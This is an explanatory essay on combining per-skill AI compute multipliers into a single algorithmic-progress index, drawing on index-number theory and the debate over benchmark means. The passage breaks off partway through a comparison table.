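# Combining AI capability gains across skills into a single index

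## Compute multipliers and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the yearly rate at which better methods and data reduce the computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability. Researchers, forecasters and governments mostly quote it as one number, such as "three times a year", but the improvements differ across skills. A new training method may make a model far better at writing software, somewhat better at mathematics and no better at recalling facts, so producing one number requires deciding how to combine these changes. Economists had the same problem with prices, since bread, rent and petrol rarely rise at the same rate. They responded with the index, which combines many separate changes into a single number using a stated formula and weights.

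Any figure for algorithmic progress depends on two measurements, benchmark scores and training compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and it usually tests one skill, meaning an ability that testers can measure separately, such as coding. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers pay for more compute because it improves performance across many tasks. The improvement is regular enough that compute can serve as a unit for measuring it.

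### Reading a multiplier off two curves

Benchmark scores are a poor unit for combining gains across skills. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, pointed out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. Other benchmarks use chess-style ratings or error measures, which can't be converted to percentages. We can instead measure each improvement by the increase in training compute that would produce it.

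Take one skill and draw a graph, with training compute on the horizontal axis (on a logarithmic scale) and the score on the vertical axis. Train models of several sizes by the old method, plot their scores and join the points. Then do the same with the new method. If the new method is better, its curve lies to the left of the old one. Now pick a score and draw a horizontal line at that height. The line crosses the new curve at some amount of compute, C<sub>new</sub>, and the old curve at a larger amount, C<sub>old</sub>. The compute multiplier for the skill is the ratio

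$$m_{\text{skill}} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}},$$

the factor by which the compute needed to reach that fixed level has fallen. Equal ratios take up equal distances on a logarithmic axis, so the multiplier is simply the horizontal gap between the curves. The vertical gap answers a different question, namely how much better a model gets for the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways, but only the horizontal gap comes in a unit that every benchmark shares.

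*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 passage in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains the idea in dollars. In his example, a twofold compute multiplier lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Using the same factor at both scores assumes that the two curves are parallel.

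The compute multiplier between two methods can change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares how performance improves with scale for the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The research institute Epoch AI puts the transformer's advantage in those experiments at 6.3 times at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. The choice of baseline matters as much as the scale. The paper's multiplier grows about 63% a year when the LSTM is the baseline, but the same sequence of models shows no growth when the baseline is a standard transformer. Even for a single skill, a multiplier is therefore incomplete without a stated scale and baseline.

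### Effective compute

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as their baseline. They trained later designs until they matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and counted the operations each needed. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved every 16 months. The figure depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44 times to 30.

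They then joined this to the growth in compute itself. Between 2012 and 2018 the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and over the same years the gain in efficiency on the AlexNet test was 25-fold (the 44 includes a design from 2019). Developers had more compute, and each unit of it did more, so the two factors multiply: 300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million. This product is the growth in effective compute. In general,

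$$\text{effective compute} = m \times C,$$

where C is training compute and m is one multiplier that stands for all algorithmic gains. The idea rests on a counterfactual. Imagine taking the methods of 2012 and scaling them up, with more data, more parameters and some tuning but nothing cleverer, until they matched the best systems of 2018. Effective compute is what that exercise would have cost.

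The m in this sum came from image classification, while the C came from the largest training runs of the period, among which Hernandez and Brown counted game-playing and language systems. The sum therefore used one skill's rate for all of them, although their own data showed that rates differed widely between skills. In machine translation, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell 61-fold in three years, or about fourfold a year, compared with about 1.7-fold a year for image classification. They also found an 8-fold gain in Go over one year and a 5-fold gain in the video game Dota over two months, but cautioned that each was largely the work of a single research group.

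Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low, and not only because progress in translation was faster. Efficiency gains on a skill can be measured only once some model has the skill, and much of the progress may come before that. They estimated that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody ran that experiment, so the measured efficiency gains don't include such a factor.

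Multiplying the two terms also requires that they not overlap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of double counting. A company buys more chips, but the larger cluster runs at 40% of its potential, down from 60% for the smaller one. Engineers then raise this back to 60%. If the company counts that improvement as a 1.5-fold compute multiplier, and an outside analyst multiplies it by the growth in chips, the analyst counts the same gain twice.

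### The compute-equivalent gain

Hernandez and Brown trained each network from scratch. Much of the improvement in language models comes later, after the long first stage (pretraining) in which the model learns to predict text. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed these post-training enhancements. They include teaching a model to use a calculator or a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, picking the best of many candidate answers, and fine-tuning, which is a short round of extra training on selected data. Such techniques help with different tasks, so the survey needed what its abstract calls a "common currency". It used the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, which takes four steps to calculate:

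1. Measure the score p of a model with training compute C and no enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model with the same training compute and the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ at which a model without the enhancement would reach p*.
4. Divide: the CEG is C′/C.

The third step is the hardest. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on results from other papers, which sometimes included a larger model that gave a lower bound on the gain. In one experiment on mathematical word problems, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 answers to each question and a second model trained as a checker chose one. The pair outscored a 175-billion-parameter model that had no checker and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so checking was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

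In other cases they assumed that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. For an improved way of training the checker, 200 times more compute added 20 points, while the improvement added 8. That gives a CEG of 200<sup>8/20</sup>, or about 8. If the extra compute had added only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have had a CEG of 200<sup>8/10</sup>, or about 69. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high CEG can mean either that an enhancement is strong or that extra compute does little for that benchmark.

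Most of the enhancements in the survey had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI, which collaborated on the study, summarised the gains as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost. These figures come from the techniques and models of the time, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, so they are not current estimates. The survey's evidence of how much a single enhancement's gain can vary from task to task is less dated.

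An enhancement's CEG can vary widely between benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM fine-tuned on cleaned scientific text, had a CEG of about 1,700 on MATH, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, but about 5 on GSM8k, a set of simpler word problems. They considered some of their straight-line estimates implausibly high, but their cruder bounds are also far apart, at more than 67 on MATH and less than 9 on GSM8k. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings to follow instructions, had a CEG above 3,900 on those ratings and no gain on many standard language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues caution that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to improve many skills at once.

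The CEG and the compute multiplier both compare how much compute two methods need for the same performance, but they do so at different performance levels. The CEG is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to increase to match the new method's score. The multiplier is the factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Suppose the new method at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP matches the old one at 10<sup>25</sup>, and at 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> it matches the old one at 10<sup>24</sup>. For a developer with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the CEG is 10, but the multiplier at the old method's score is only about 3.3. The two figures are equal when the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every performance level.

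### Catch-up and frontier progress

Researchers face a similar choice when they turn multipliers into yearly rates, which can measure either catch-up or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after some model has reached it. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to the most capable models, for a given growth in compute. The distinction comes from a December 2025 post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

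Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating the counterfactual in Hernandez and Brown's definition. The usual workaround is to train models of different sizes with the old method and extrapolate their curve to an untested scale.

There is no reason to expect the catch-up and frontier multipliers to match. Catch-up may be faster because a strong model can generate training data for smaller ones (distillation), which makes its abilities easy to copy without improving the next frontier model. Its success also shows rivals that the goal is reachable. But if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, an old method would need an enormous amount of it to match a new one, and the frontier multiplier would be larger. The post estimates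 catch-up at 16 to 60 times a year over 2023–2025, far above the roughly 3 times a year that Ho and colleagues published in 2024 for pretraining. Part of the gap may be an artefact. A commenter on the post objected that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models do more of their computing when someone uses them, which a count of training compute leaves out.

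The frontier rate is the relevant rate for effective compute. A regulator who wants to know how soon small developers could reach a dangerous capability needs the catch-up rate.

### One multiplier per skill

Most calculations that use these rates need a single figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes capability depend on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies yearly rates for compute, pretraining and post-training to get more than 30 times a year. In arms control, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that, at 3 times a year, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later, so inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues, by the same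 reasoning, that legal thresholds on training compute must fall as methods improve.

The latest proposals to limit the pace of AI development also use a common measure. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders then backed this measure for shared limits on capability. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

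Each measurement covers one skill, which makes them hard to combine into a single index. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in one year a developer adopts a new training method, and that the old method needed 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to reach a fixed level in each of three skills.

| Skill | Compute by the old method (FLOP) | Compute by the new method (FLOP) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
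| Coding | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | m<sub>coding</sub> = 16 |
| Mathematics | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | m<sub>mathematics</sub> = 4 |
| Factual recall | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | m<sub>recall</sub> = 1 |

The spread is small compared with Minerva's. If the developer trains one model by the new method with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the multipliers hold at that scale, its effective compute is 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for coding, 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for mathematics and 10<sup>25</sup> for factual recall. The formula for effective compute takes only one value of m, but this training run has three.

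## When separate gains can be expressed as one number

One value of m can describe gains in many skills without any weights, but only under an exact condition. To state it, let g<sub>i</sub>(C) be the level of skill i that the old method reaches with training compute C, and let h<sub>i</sub>(C) be the level that the new method reaches. Assume that more compute always raises the level. The compute multiplier for skill i, read at the level the new method reaches, is the number m<sub>i</sub> for which

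$$h_i(C) = g_i(m_i \times C).$$

In words, the new method does as well on skill i with compute C as the old method would with m<sub>i</sub> times as much.

### Equal multipliers and parallel curves

Suppose a developer trains a model with C FLOP by the new method and calls it equivalent to an old-method model trained with E FLOP. For this to hold for every skill, E must equal m<sub>coding</sub> × C, m<sub>mathematics</sub> × C and m<sub>recall</sub> × C, so the three multipliers must be equal. E can then be calculated without weighting the skills by importance, because they have all improved by the same factor.

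That covers a single training run. The formula for effective compute asks for more, because it applies the same m to runs of every size, so the multipliers must also stay the same as compute grows. On a logarithmic axis, each skill's new curve must then be its old curve moved to the left, parallel to it, and the distance must be the same for every skill. The two conditions together amount to

$$\text{level of skill } i = G_i(A \times C),$$

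where A is one number for each method and G<sub>i</sub> is one curve for each skill. The curves can have any shape and can differ between skills, but every skill has to depend on the same product A × C.

Each model can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for each skill. As a developer scales up the old method, the resulting models form a single path. A new model has an exact old-method equivalent only if its point lies on that path. With multipliers of 16 for coding, 4 for mathematics and 1 for factual recall, the point is off the path, because an old-method run large enough to match the new model at coding would beat it at mathematics and factual recall. Real benchmark scores also vary along more than one dimension.

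Economists have a theorem much like the equal-multiplier condition. Diewert (1980), in *Aggregation Problems in the Measurement of Capital*, explains John Hicks's result that if the prices of a group of goods all change in the same proportion, the group behaves like a single good. The theorem restricts only the prices and assumes nothing special about tastes or technology. Diewert adds that approximate proportionality may be good enough for empirical work. By the same reasoning, if the three multipliers were 2.9, 3.0 and 3.2, a single figure of 3 would be close enough.

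### A multiplier that grows with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the most direct evidence on whether curves are parallel, but only for pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) of text it hasn't seen. The researchers trained small transformers, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of broadly similar size on the same collection of web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They estimated that no model could get the loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable, so they subtracted 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the remainder.

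The remaining error fell in proportion to C<sup>−0.093</sup> for the transformer and C<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Setting the fitted curves equal shows that its multiplier rises with the transformer's compute as C<sup>0.093/0.067 − 1</sup>, or about C<sup>0.39</sup>, so every tenfold increase in compute makes the multiplier about 2.4 times larger. This roughly matches the gaps measured in the experiments, which grew about fourfold over a thirtyfold increase in compute.

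Most later improvements behaved differently. The researchers built a "retro" transformer by putting back older versions of four components, including the activation function and the way the network encodes word order. Its exponent was −0.089, close to the modern version's −0.093, so the parallel-curve condition nearly holds for these improvements. The four improvements gave a combined gain of only 1.33 times, while changing one component at a time and multiplying the results would have predicted 3.43. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T. The gains from separate improvements therefore can't simply be multiplied together, even on a single measure.

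They found one other improvement that depended strongly on scale. Developers had been following a 2020 recipe that put most of any extra compute into larger models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" recipe increased training data and model size in step. The researchers calculated the effect of this change rather than testing it by experiment. The multiplier first shrinks and then grows as compute increases.

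They extrapolated to 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which their trend line gives for a notable model in 2025. At that scale the total gain over the LSTM is 21,400-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 846 and the new recipe for nearly 10. Together these make up 91% of the total, measured on a log scale because the factors multiply. For 2012–2023 they estimate a 6,930-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published models.

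A multiplier that grows with scale also explains how progress can be 63% a year against the LSTM and zero against a standard transformer. The calculation uses a sequence of models that share one design and differ only in training compute, which grows each year. The multiplier against the LSTM keeps rising without any new invention because each year's larger run benefits more from an old one. The product m × C still gives the correct LSTM equivalent for each model, but it would be a mistake to treat 63% as the contribution of research or to expect it to continue if compute stopped growing.

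The extrapolation is the weak part of the study. Epoch AI notes that the experiments covered 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and less than 10<sup>17</sup> for the LSTM, so the estimates at 10<sup>23</sup> reach about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The paper's sensitivity analysis widens or narrows the difference between the two exponents by 25%. If the curves must pass through the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain by 2023 ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that restriction, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The central estimate in this analysis is 3,360-fold, about half the figure in the main text. In every variant, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

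The baseline could also be off. The researchers found little published work on scaling LSTMs and say better settings might narrow the gap. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, reduced the loss of one of their LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9. The researchers also ran no experiments on better training data. I trust the direction of the result, that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, much more than any of the totals.

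If the old method's curve levels off below the score that the new method reaches, no amount of compute closes the gap, and the multiplier is undefined (informally, infinite). For example, a model that accepts only text can't describe a photograph, however long its developer trains it. An index that leaves out such skills omits some of the most important progress.

### Valuing the whole profile

When the multipliers differ, a single number needs some way of comparing one set of skill levels with another. Let V be a valuation, a rule that gives a number to a model's whole profile of skills and rises when any skill improves. Effective compute is then the compute E that the old method would need to reach equal value:

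$$V\big(g_1(E), \dots, g_n(E)\big) = V\big(h_1(C), \dots, h_n(C)\big).$$

The combined multiplier is E/C. In the three-skill example, a software company that cares only about coding would get 16 and a publisher of reference works that cares only about recall would get 1, and both would be correct.

Whatever V we choose, the combined multiplier lies between the smallest and largest of the separate ones. If we multiplied the old method's compute by the smallest, the resulting model would be no better than the new one at any skill, and if we multiplied it by the largest, the resulting model would be no worse at any skill. The wider this range, the more the weights could matter. The range is narrow for multipliers of 2.9 to 3.2, but for Minerva's two mathematics benchmarks it is so wide that a combined figure is of little use unless we also know the valuation.

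The definition has the same structure as the cost-of-living index that the Russian economist Konüs proposed in 1924. A household faces one set of prices last year and another this year. Konüs asked for the least money it would need at each set of prices to be equally well off, and divided the new amount by the old. In Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, the formula is

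$$\text{cost-of-living index} = \frac{\text{least cost of living standard } u \text{ at new prices}}{\text{least cost of living standard } u \text{ at old prices}}.$$

For AI, compute replaces money, the training method replaces prices, and V replaces the living standard. The combined multiplier is the inverse of Konüs's ratio because it measures a fall in the compute needed to reach a given V. The index also depends on u, the living standard chosen for the comparison, so Konüs's formula defines a family of indexes, one for each u.

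### One training run and the slowest skill

Price statisticians can often infer what households value from their purchases instead of asking them. They weight food prices by the share of the budget spent on food. Skills can't be weighted by their shares of training compute in the same way, because the same computation improves several skills at once, which economists call joint production. Training a model on a programming manual, for example, improves its coding, reasoning and factual knowledge together. Developers can aim later stages of training at one skill, but those stages build on a base that all the skills share.

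What happens if we refuse to trade one skill against another? The following is a derivation from the definitions, not an experimental finding, and it assumes that each multiplier is constant. Start with an old-method run of compute C<sub>old</sub>, and look for the smallest new-method run that is at least as good at every skill. To match skill i, the new run needs C<sub>old</sub>/m<sub>i</sub>. One run supplies all the skills, so these requirements don't add up. The run simply has to be large enough for the most demanding of them, which is the skill with the smallest multiplier:

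$$C_{\text{new}} = \max_i \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{m_i} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{\min_i m_i}.$$

The combined multiplier is therefore the smallest of the separate ones. In the three-skill example it is 1, because matching the old model's recall takes as much compute as before. A developer who needs to match the old model on all three skills saves no compute. Dropping recall raises the combined multiplier to 4, and adding a skill can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

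If we instead require a run using the old method to be at least as good as the new model at every skill, it has to match the new model's coding, which takes 16 times as much compute. So the multiplier can range from 1, if we require matching the old model at every skill, to 16, if we require matching the new one.

Economists draw this refusal as an L-shaped indifference curve, on which extra bread never makes up for less butter. Diewert notes that such curves don't generally fit people's behavior, because people buy more of whatever gets cheaper. Most AI users would probably accept slightly worse recall for much better coding, so the smallest multiplier is too pessimistic as a general measure. It is the right measure for someone who has to replace an existing model without getting worse at any skill.

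### Separability

Any other answer depends on V, and V may depend on more than the model. A programmer with a good search engine has less use for a model's memory than one working offline, and so would give up more recall for the same gain in coding. If so, no single score for the model will serve both of them. For such a score to exist, the value of the model has to take the form

$$\text{value} = U\big(S(s_1, \dots, s_n),\, z\big),$$

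where s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the skill levels, z is everything else that matters (tools, price, speed) and S is the score. Skills affect value only through S. This condition is separability, and it goes back to Leontief (1947), in *A note on the interrelation of subsets of independent variables*. In practice it means that the rate at which users would trade coding for recall must not depend on anything in z.

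Separability also determines whether we can build an index in stages. We can combine several programming benchmarks into one coding score, then combine that score with other skills, if the trade-off between the programming benchmarks doesn't depend on how good the model is at other skills, such as recall. The parallel-curve condition is another example of separability, since it requires the method and the compute to combine into one quantity, A × C, before they affect any skill.

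Diewert treats separability as the second general justification for combining goods, alongside Hicks's proportional prices, but notes that it may not hold in practice and that, even when it does, nobody knows the formula for S. Fisher (1969), in *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions*, found that even an approximate aggregate needs the conditions for separability to hold approximately, unless the functions involved become increasingly irregular as the approximation improves.

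### Homotheticity and the reference level

Even after we settle on V, the combined multiplier may change with the size of the models we compare, although every separate multiplier is constant. *How to Measure Living Standards and Productivity* (Oulton, 2009) illustrates the problem with food prices. The working-class households that Ernst Engel studied in 1857 spent 60% of their budgets on food, while a modern British household spends about 15% on food to eat at home. After the same 20% rise in food prices, the 1857 households would need close to 12% more money to be as well off as before, and the modern household would need at most 3% more.

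The difference disappears only if households at every income divide their budgets in the same way when they face the same prices. Economists call such preferences homothetic. The living standard can then be scaled so that doubling the quantity of everything doubles it. In Diewert's proof, the least cost of reaching living standard u is u multiplied by the cost of one unit, so u cancels from the top and bottom of the cost-of-living index. Only the two unit costs remain, and the whole family of indexes reduces to one. Konüs and Byushgens first showed this in 1926, and Diewert credits Shephard, along with Samuelson and Swamy (1974) in *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality*, with developing this branch of the theory. The assumption is false for real households, because studies have repeatedly confirmed that richer households spend a smaller share on food.

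The argument carries over to compute. Measure each skill by the compute that the old method would need to reach its level, which is m<sub>i</sub>C for the new model and simply E for every skill of an old-method model. Write W for the valuation in these units, and assume that W is homothetic, scaled so that doubling every entry doubles the value. The new model is worth C × W(m<sub>1</sub>, …, m<sub>n</sub>) and the old-method model E × W(1, …, 1). Setting these equal gives

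$$\frac{E}{C} = \frac{W(m_1, \dots, m_n)}{W(1, \dots, 1)}.$$

C has dropped out, so one number serves for runs of every size, and W is a formula for averaging the multipliers.

Without homotheticity, the combined index still depends on C. Suppose the multiplier is 1 for recall and 16 for coding at every scale. Measure compute in units of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and suppose users value a model at √r + c, where r and c are its effective compute for recall and coding. Users then care mainly about recall in small models and coding in large ones.

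| Training compute of the new model (FLOP) | Value (√r + c) | Old-method compute for equal value (FLOP) | Combined multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.1 + 0.16 = 0.26 | 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4.6 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 + 16 = 17 | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 13 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 10 + 1,600 = 1,610 | 1.57 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 15.7 |

The method, the users and the separate multipliers are the same in every row. A forecaster who measured the combined gain on small models and used it to predict the gain on large ones would underestimate that gain by a factor of more than three.

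Diewert thinks homotheticity is probably an acceptable approximation within narrow groups of similar goods, even though it fails for whole budgets. If the same is true of skills, an index of several coding benchmarks is easier to justify than an index of everything a model can do.

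## Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of compute multipliers

When a valuation is homothetic, combining gains across skills comes down to choosing a formula for averaging the multipliers. Nearly everyone uses one of three. Give each skill a weight w<sub>i</sub>, with weights that add up to 1. Then

$$A=\sum_i w_i m_i,\qquad G=\prod_i m_i^{w_i},\qquad H=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i/m_i}.$$

A is the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. G is the geometric mean, the exponential of the average logarithm of the multipliers. H is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of 1/m<sub>i</sub>, where 1/m<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of the old compute that skill i still needs.

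For the multipliers of 16 (coding), 4 (mathematics) and 1 (factual recall), equal weights give

$$A=\frac{16+4+1}{3}=7,\qquad G=\sqrt[3]{16\times4\times1}=4,\qquad H=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{16}+\frac14+1}\approx2.3.$$

With the same weights, H is never larger than G, and G is never larger than A. The three are equal only when all the multipliers are equal, and the gap grows with the spread. With equal weights, multipliers of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.2 give three means that all round to 3.03. Multipliers of 16, 4 and 1 give an A of 7 and an H of about 2.3, so a developer could describe the same training method as a gain of either size.

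### What each mean measures

The harmonic mean measures the reduction in total compute, so it applies only when the compute used for each skill can be added up. This is possible when a developer trains a separate specialist model for each skill, but not within a single training run, where the same computation improves every skill. Suppose three specialists each took 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the old method, and take 1, 4 and 16 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the new one. The total falls from 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a factor of 2.3, which is the harmonic mean of the three multipliers (16, 4 and 1). The weights must be each skill's share of compute under the old method, and they are equal here because each specialist took a third of the old total.

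The arithmetic mean gives the same answer if we weight it by shares of the new total instead. Coding now takes 1/21 of the compute, mathematics 4/21 and recall 16/21, and

$$\frac{1}{21}\times16+\frac{4}{21}\times4+\frac{16}{21}\times1=\frac{48}{21}\approx2.3.$$

In *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, John proves the same equivalence for computers. In one example, five programs take 2,000 seconds in total on an old machine and 1,800 on a new one. The overall speedup is 1.11, which equals both the harmonic mean weighted by old times and the arithmetic mean weighted by new times. The separate speedups are 2, 1, 4, 0.8 and 1.25, so the unweighted means are 1.3 (harmonic), 1.5 (geometric) and 1.8 (arithmetic). All three are too high because the program that got slower takes half of the old machine's time.

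The unweighted arithmetic mean of 7 applies to a developer that spends equal compute on each skill under the new method. If it spends 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on each, the old method would have needed 16, 4 and 1 times as much, for a total of 21 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP instead of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This developer ends up with a much stronger coding model than the one in the previous example. When the bundle of work changes between two dates, weighting by the old bundle (a Laspeyres index) gives a different saving from weighting by the new one (a Paasche index).

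The geometric mean assumes that the share of compute spent on each skill never changes. With the new method, a developer that always spends a third of its compute on each skill gets 16 times as much effective compute for coding, 4 times as much for mathematics and the same amount for recall. If it values equal percentage gains in effective compute equally across skills, it would need four times the budget to do as well with the old method.

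For one general-purpose model there is no total to save on, and each mean has to stand for a valuation. A user whose valuation is arithmetic treats effective compute in one skill as a perfect substitute for effective compute in another. A geometric valuation makes any doubling equally valuable, whichever skill doubles. A harmonic one gives most of the credit to improvements in weak skills. All of these belong to one family, the power means:

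$$M_p=\Big(\sum_i w_i\,m_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

with p = 1 for the arithmetic mean, p = −1 for the harmonic, and the geometric as the limit when p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, M<sub>p</sub> approaches the smallest multiplier, which is the right answer for someone who refuses to trade one skill against another. As p rises without limit it approaches the largest.

### The dispute over computer benchmarks

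Computer architects have argued over which mean to use since the 1980s, because buyers want one speed rating for a machine that will run many programs. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, recommended dividing each result by that of a reference machine and taking the geometric mean of the ratios. This method is attractive because the comparison between any two machines is the same whichever machine serves as the reference.

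*Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) instead treats the time a computer takes to do a specified amount of work as the ultimate measure of its performance. A summary of speeds should therefore be inversely proportional to total time. The paper tests the three means on two programs that each perform 100 million arithmetic operations.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
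|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed (million operations a second) | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 3 finishes the work 25 times as fast as computer 1, but the arithmetic mean rates computer 1 as ten times faster. The geometric mean rates computers 1 and 2 as equally fast, although one takes nine times as long as the other. Only the harmonic mean tracks total time. A textbook supplement, *Choosing the Right Mean*, uses the same times for its first two computers and calculates that they would tie only if a user ran program 1 a hundred times as often as program 2. It adds that with three or more computers, generally no workload matches the geometric mean's results.

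Smith also reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper, with three processors and two programs weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Processor Y is the slowest by weighted total time, 36% behind processor X, but the fastest by weighted geometric mean, taking 13% less time than X. Smith called the geometric mean consistent but "consistently wrong", and recommended handling shifting references by adding up the times before dividing by the reference.

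Iqbal and John (2010), in *Confusion by All Means*, noted that SPEC, which publishes the industry's standard benchmark suites, still used the geometric mean despite the criticism. They also described a defence by Mashey, who regarded the programs in a suite as a sample from a larger population. On that view, nobody will run exactly those programs, so their total time isn't especially important, and the right mean depends on how speeds are distributed in the population.

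Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, distinguishes between estimating a typical value and scoring systems in order to rank them. The right mean for a typical value depends on how the data are distributed, and the geometric mean suits data whose logarithms follow a bell curve. The right mean for a score depends on which changes should count equally. The geometric mean is right if a 10% improvement should count the same in every program, while a mean that tracks total time is right if a second saved should. Nematallah recommends the geometric mean for benchmark suites, whose programs have no inherent weights, and objects that Smith's argument assumes the programs run one after another. John sides with Smith, arguing that execution times add up and never multiply.

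I think the two sides mostly disagree about whether the total describes a workload that somebody actually runs. Smith is right about a laboratory that runs the same jobs every night. Mashey has the better case when the programs only represent a wide range of possible uses, and general-purpose AI models are closer to this second case.

The choice of mean can change which AI model ranks first. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents speed up existing software. Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean speedup, at 2.13 times, but GPT-6 Astra scores highest on the benchmark's own measure, which ranks agents in the same order as a weighted harmonic mean. The choice can also change whether a tool appears to save time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) constructs an example in which an AI tool makes tasks take 10.5% longer by the geometric mean of the time ratios and 20.9% longer by the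 arithmetic mean, yet cuts total working time by 10.4%, because it slows down the typical task and speeds up the long ones.

### Testing both arguments on multipliers

Fleming and Wallace's concern about the reference applies to compute multipliers. Suppose a developer adopts the new method and then goes back to the old one. The multipliers for going back are 1/16, 1/4 and 1, and their arithmetic mean is 0.44. Multiplying the arithmetic means for the two steps gives 7 × 0.44 ≈ 3.1, a threefold gain even though the developer is back where it began. The harmonic mean gives a threefold loss for the same round trip. The geometric mean gives 4 × 1/4 = 1, which is correct.

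Changing the reference can also reverse a ranking. The next table compares two new methods, P and Q, that could replace an old one. Its upper rows give the compute needed to reach a fixed level.

| | Old method | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Recall (10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Total, one specialist for each skill | 32 | 17 | 8 |
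| Arithmetic mean multiplier, old method as reference | 1 | 8.5 | 4 |
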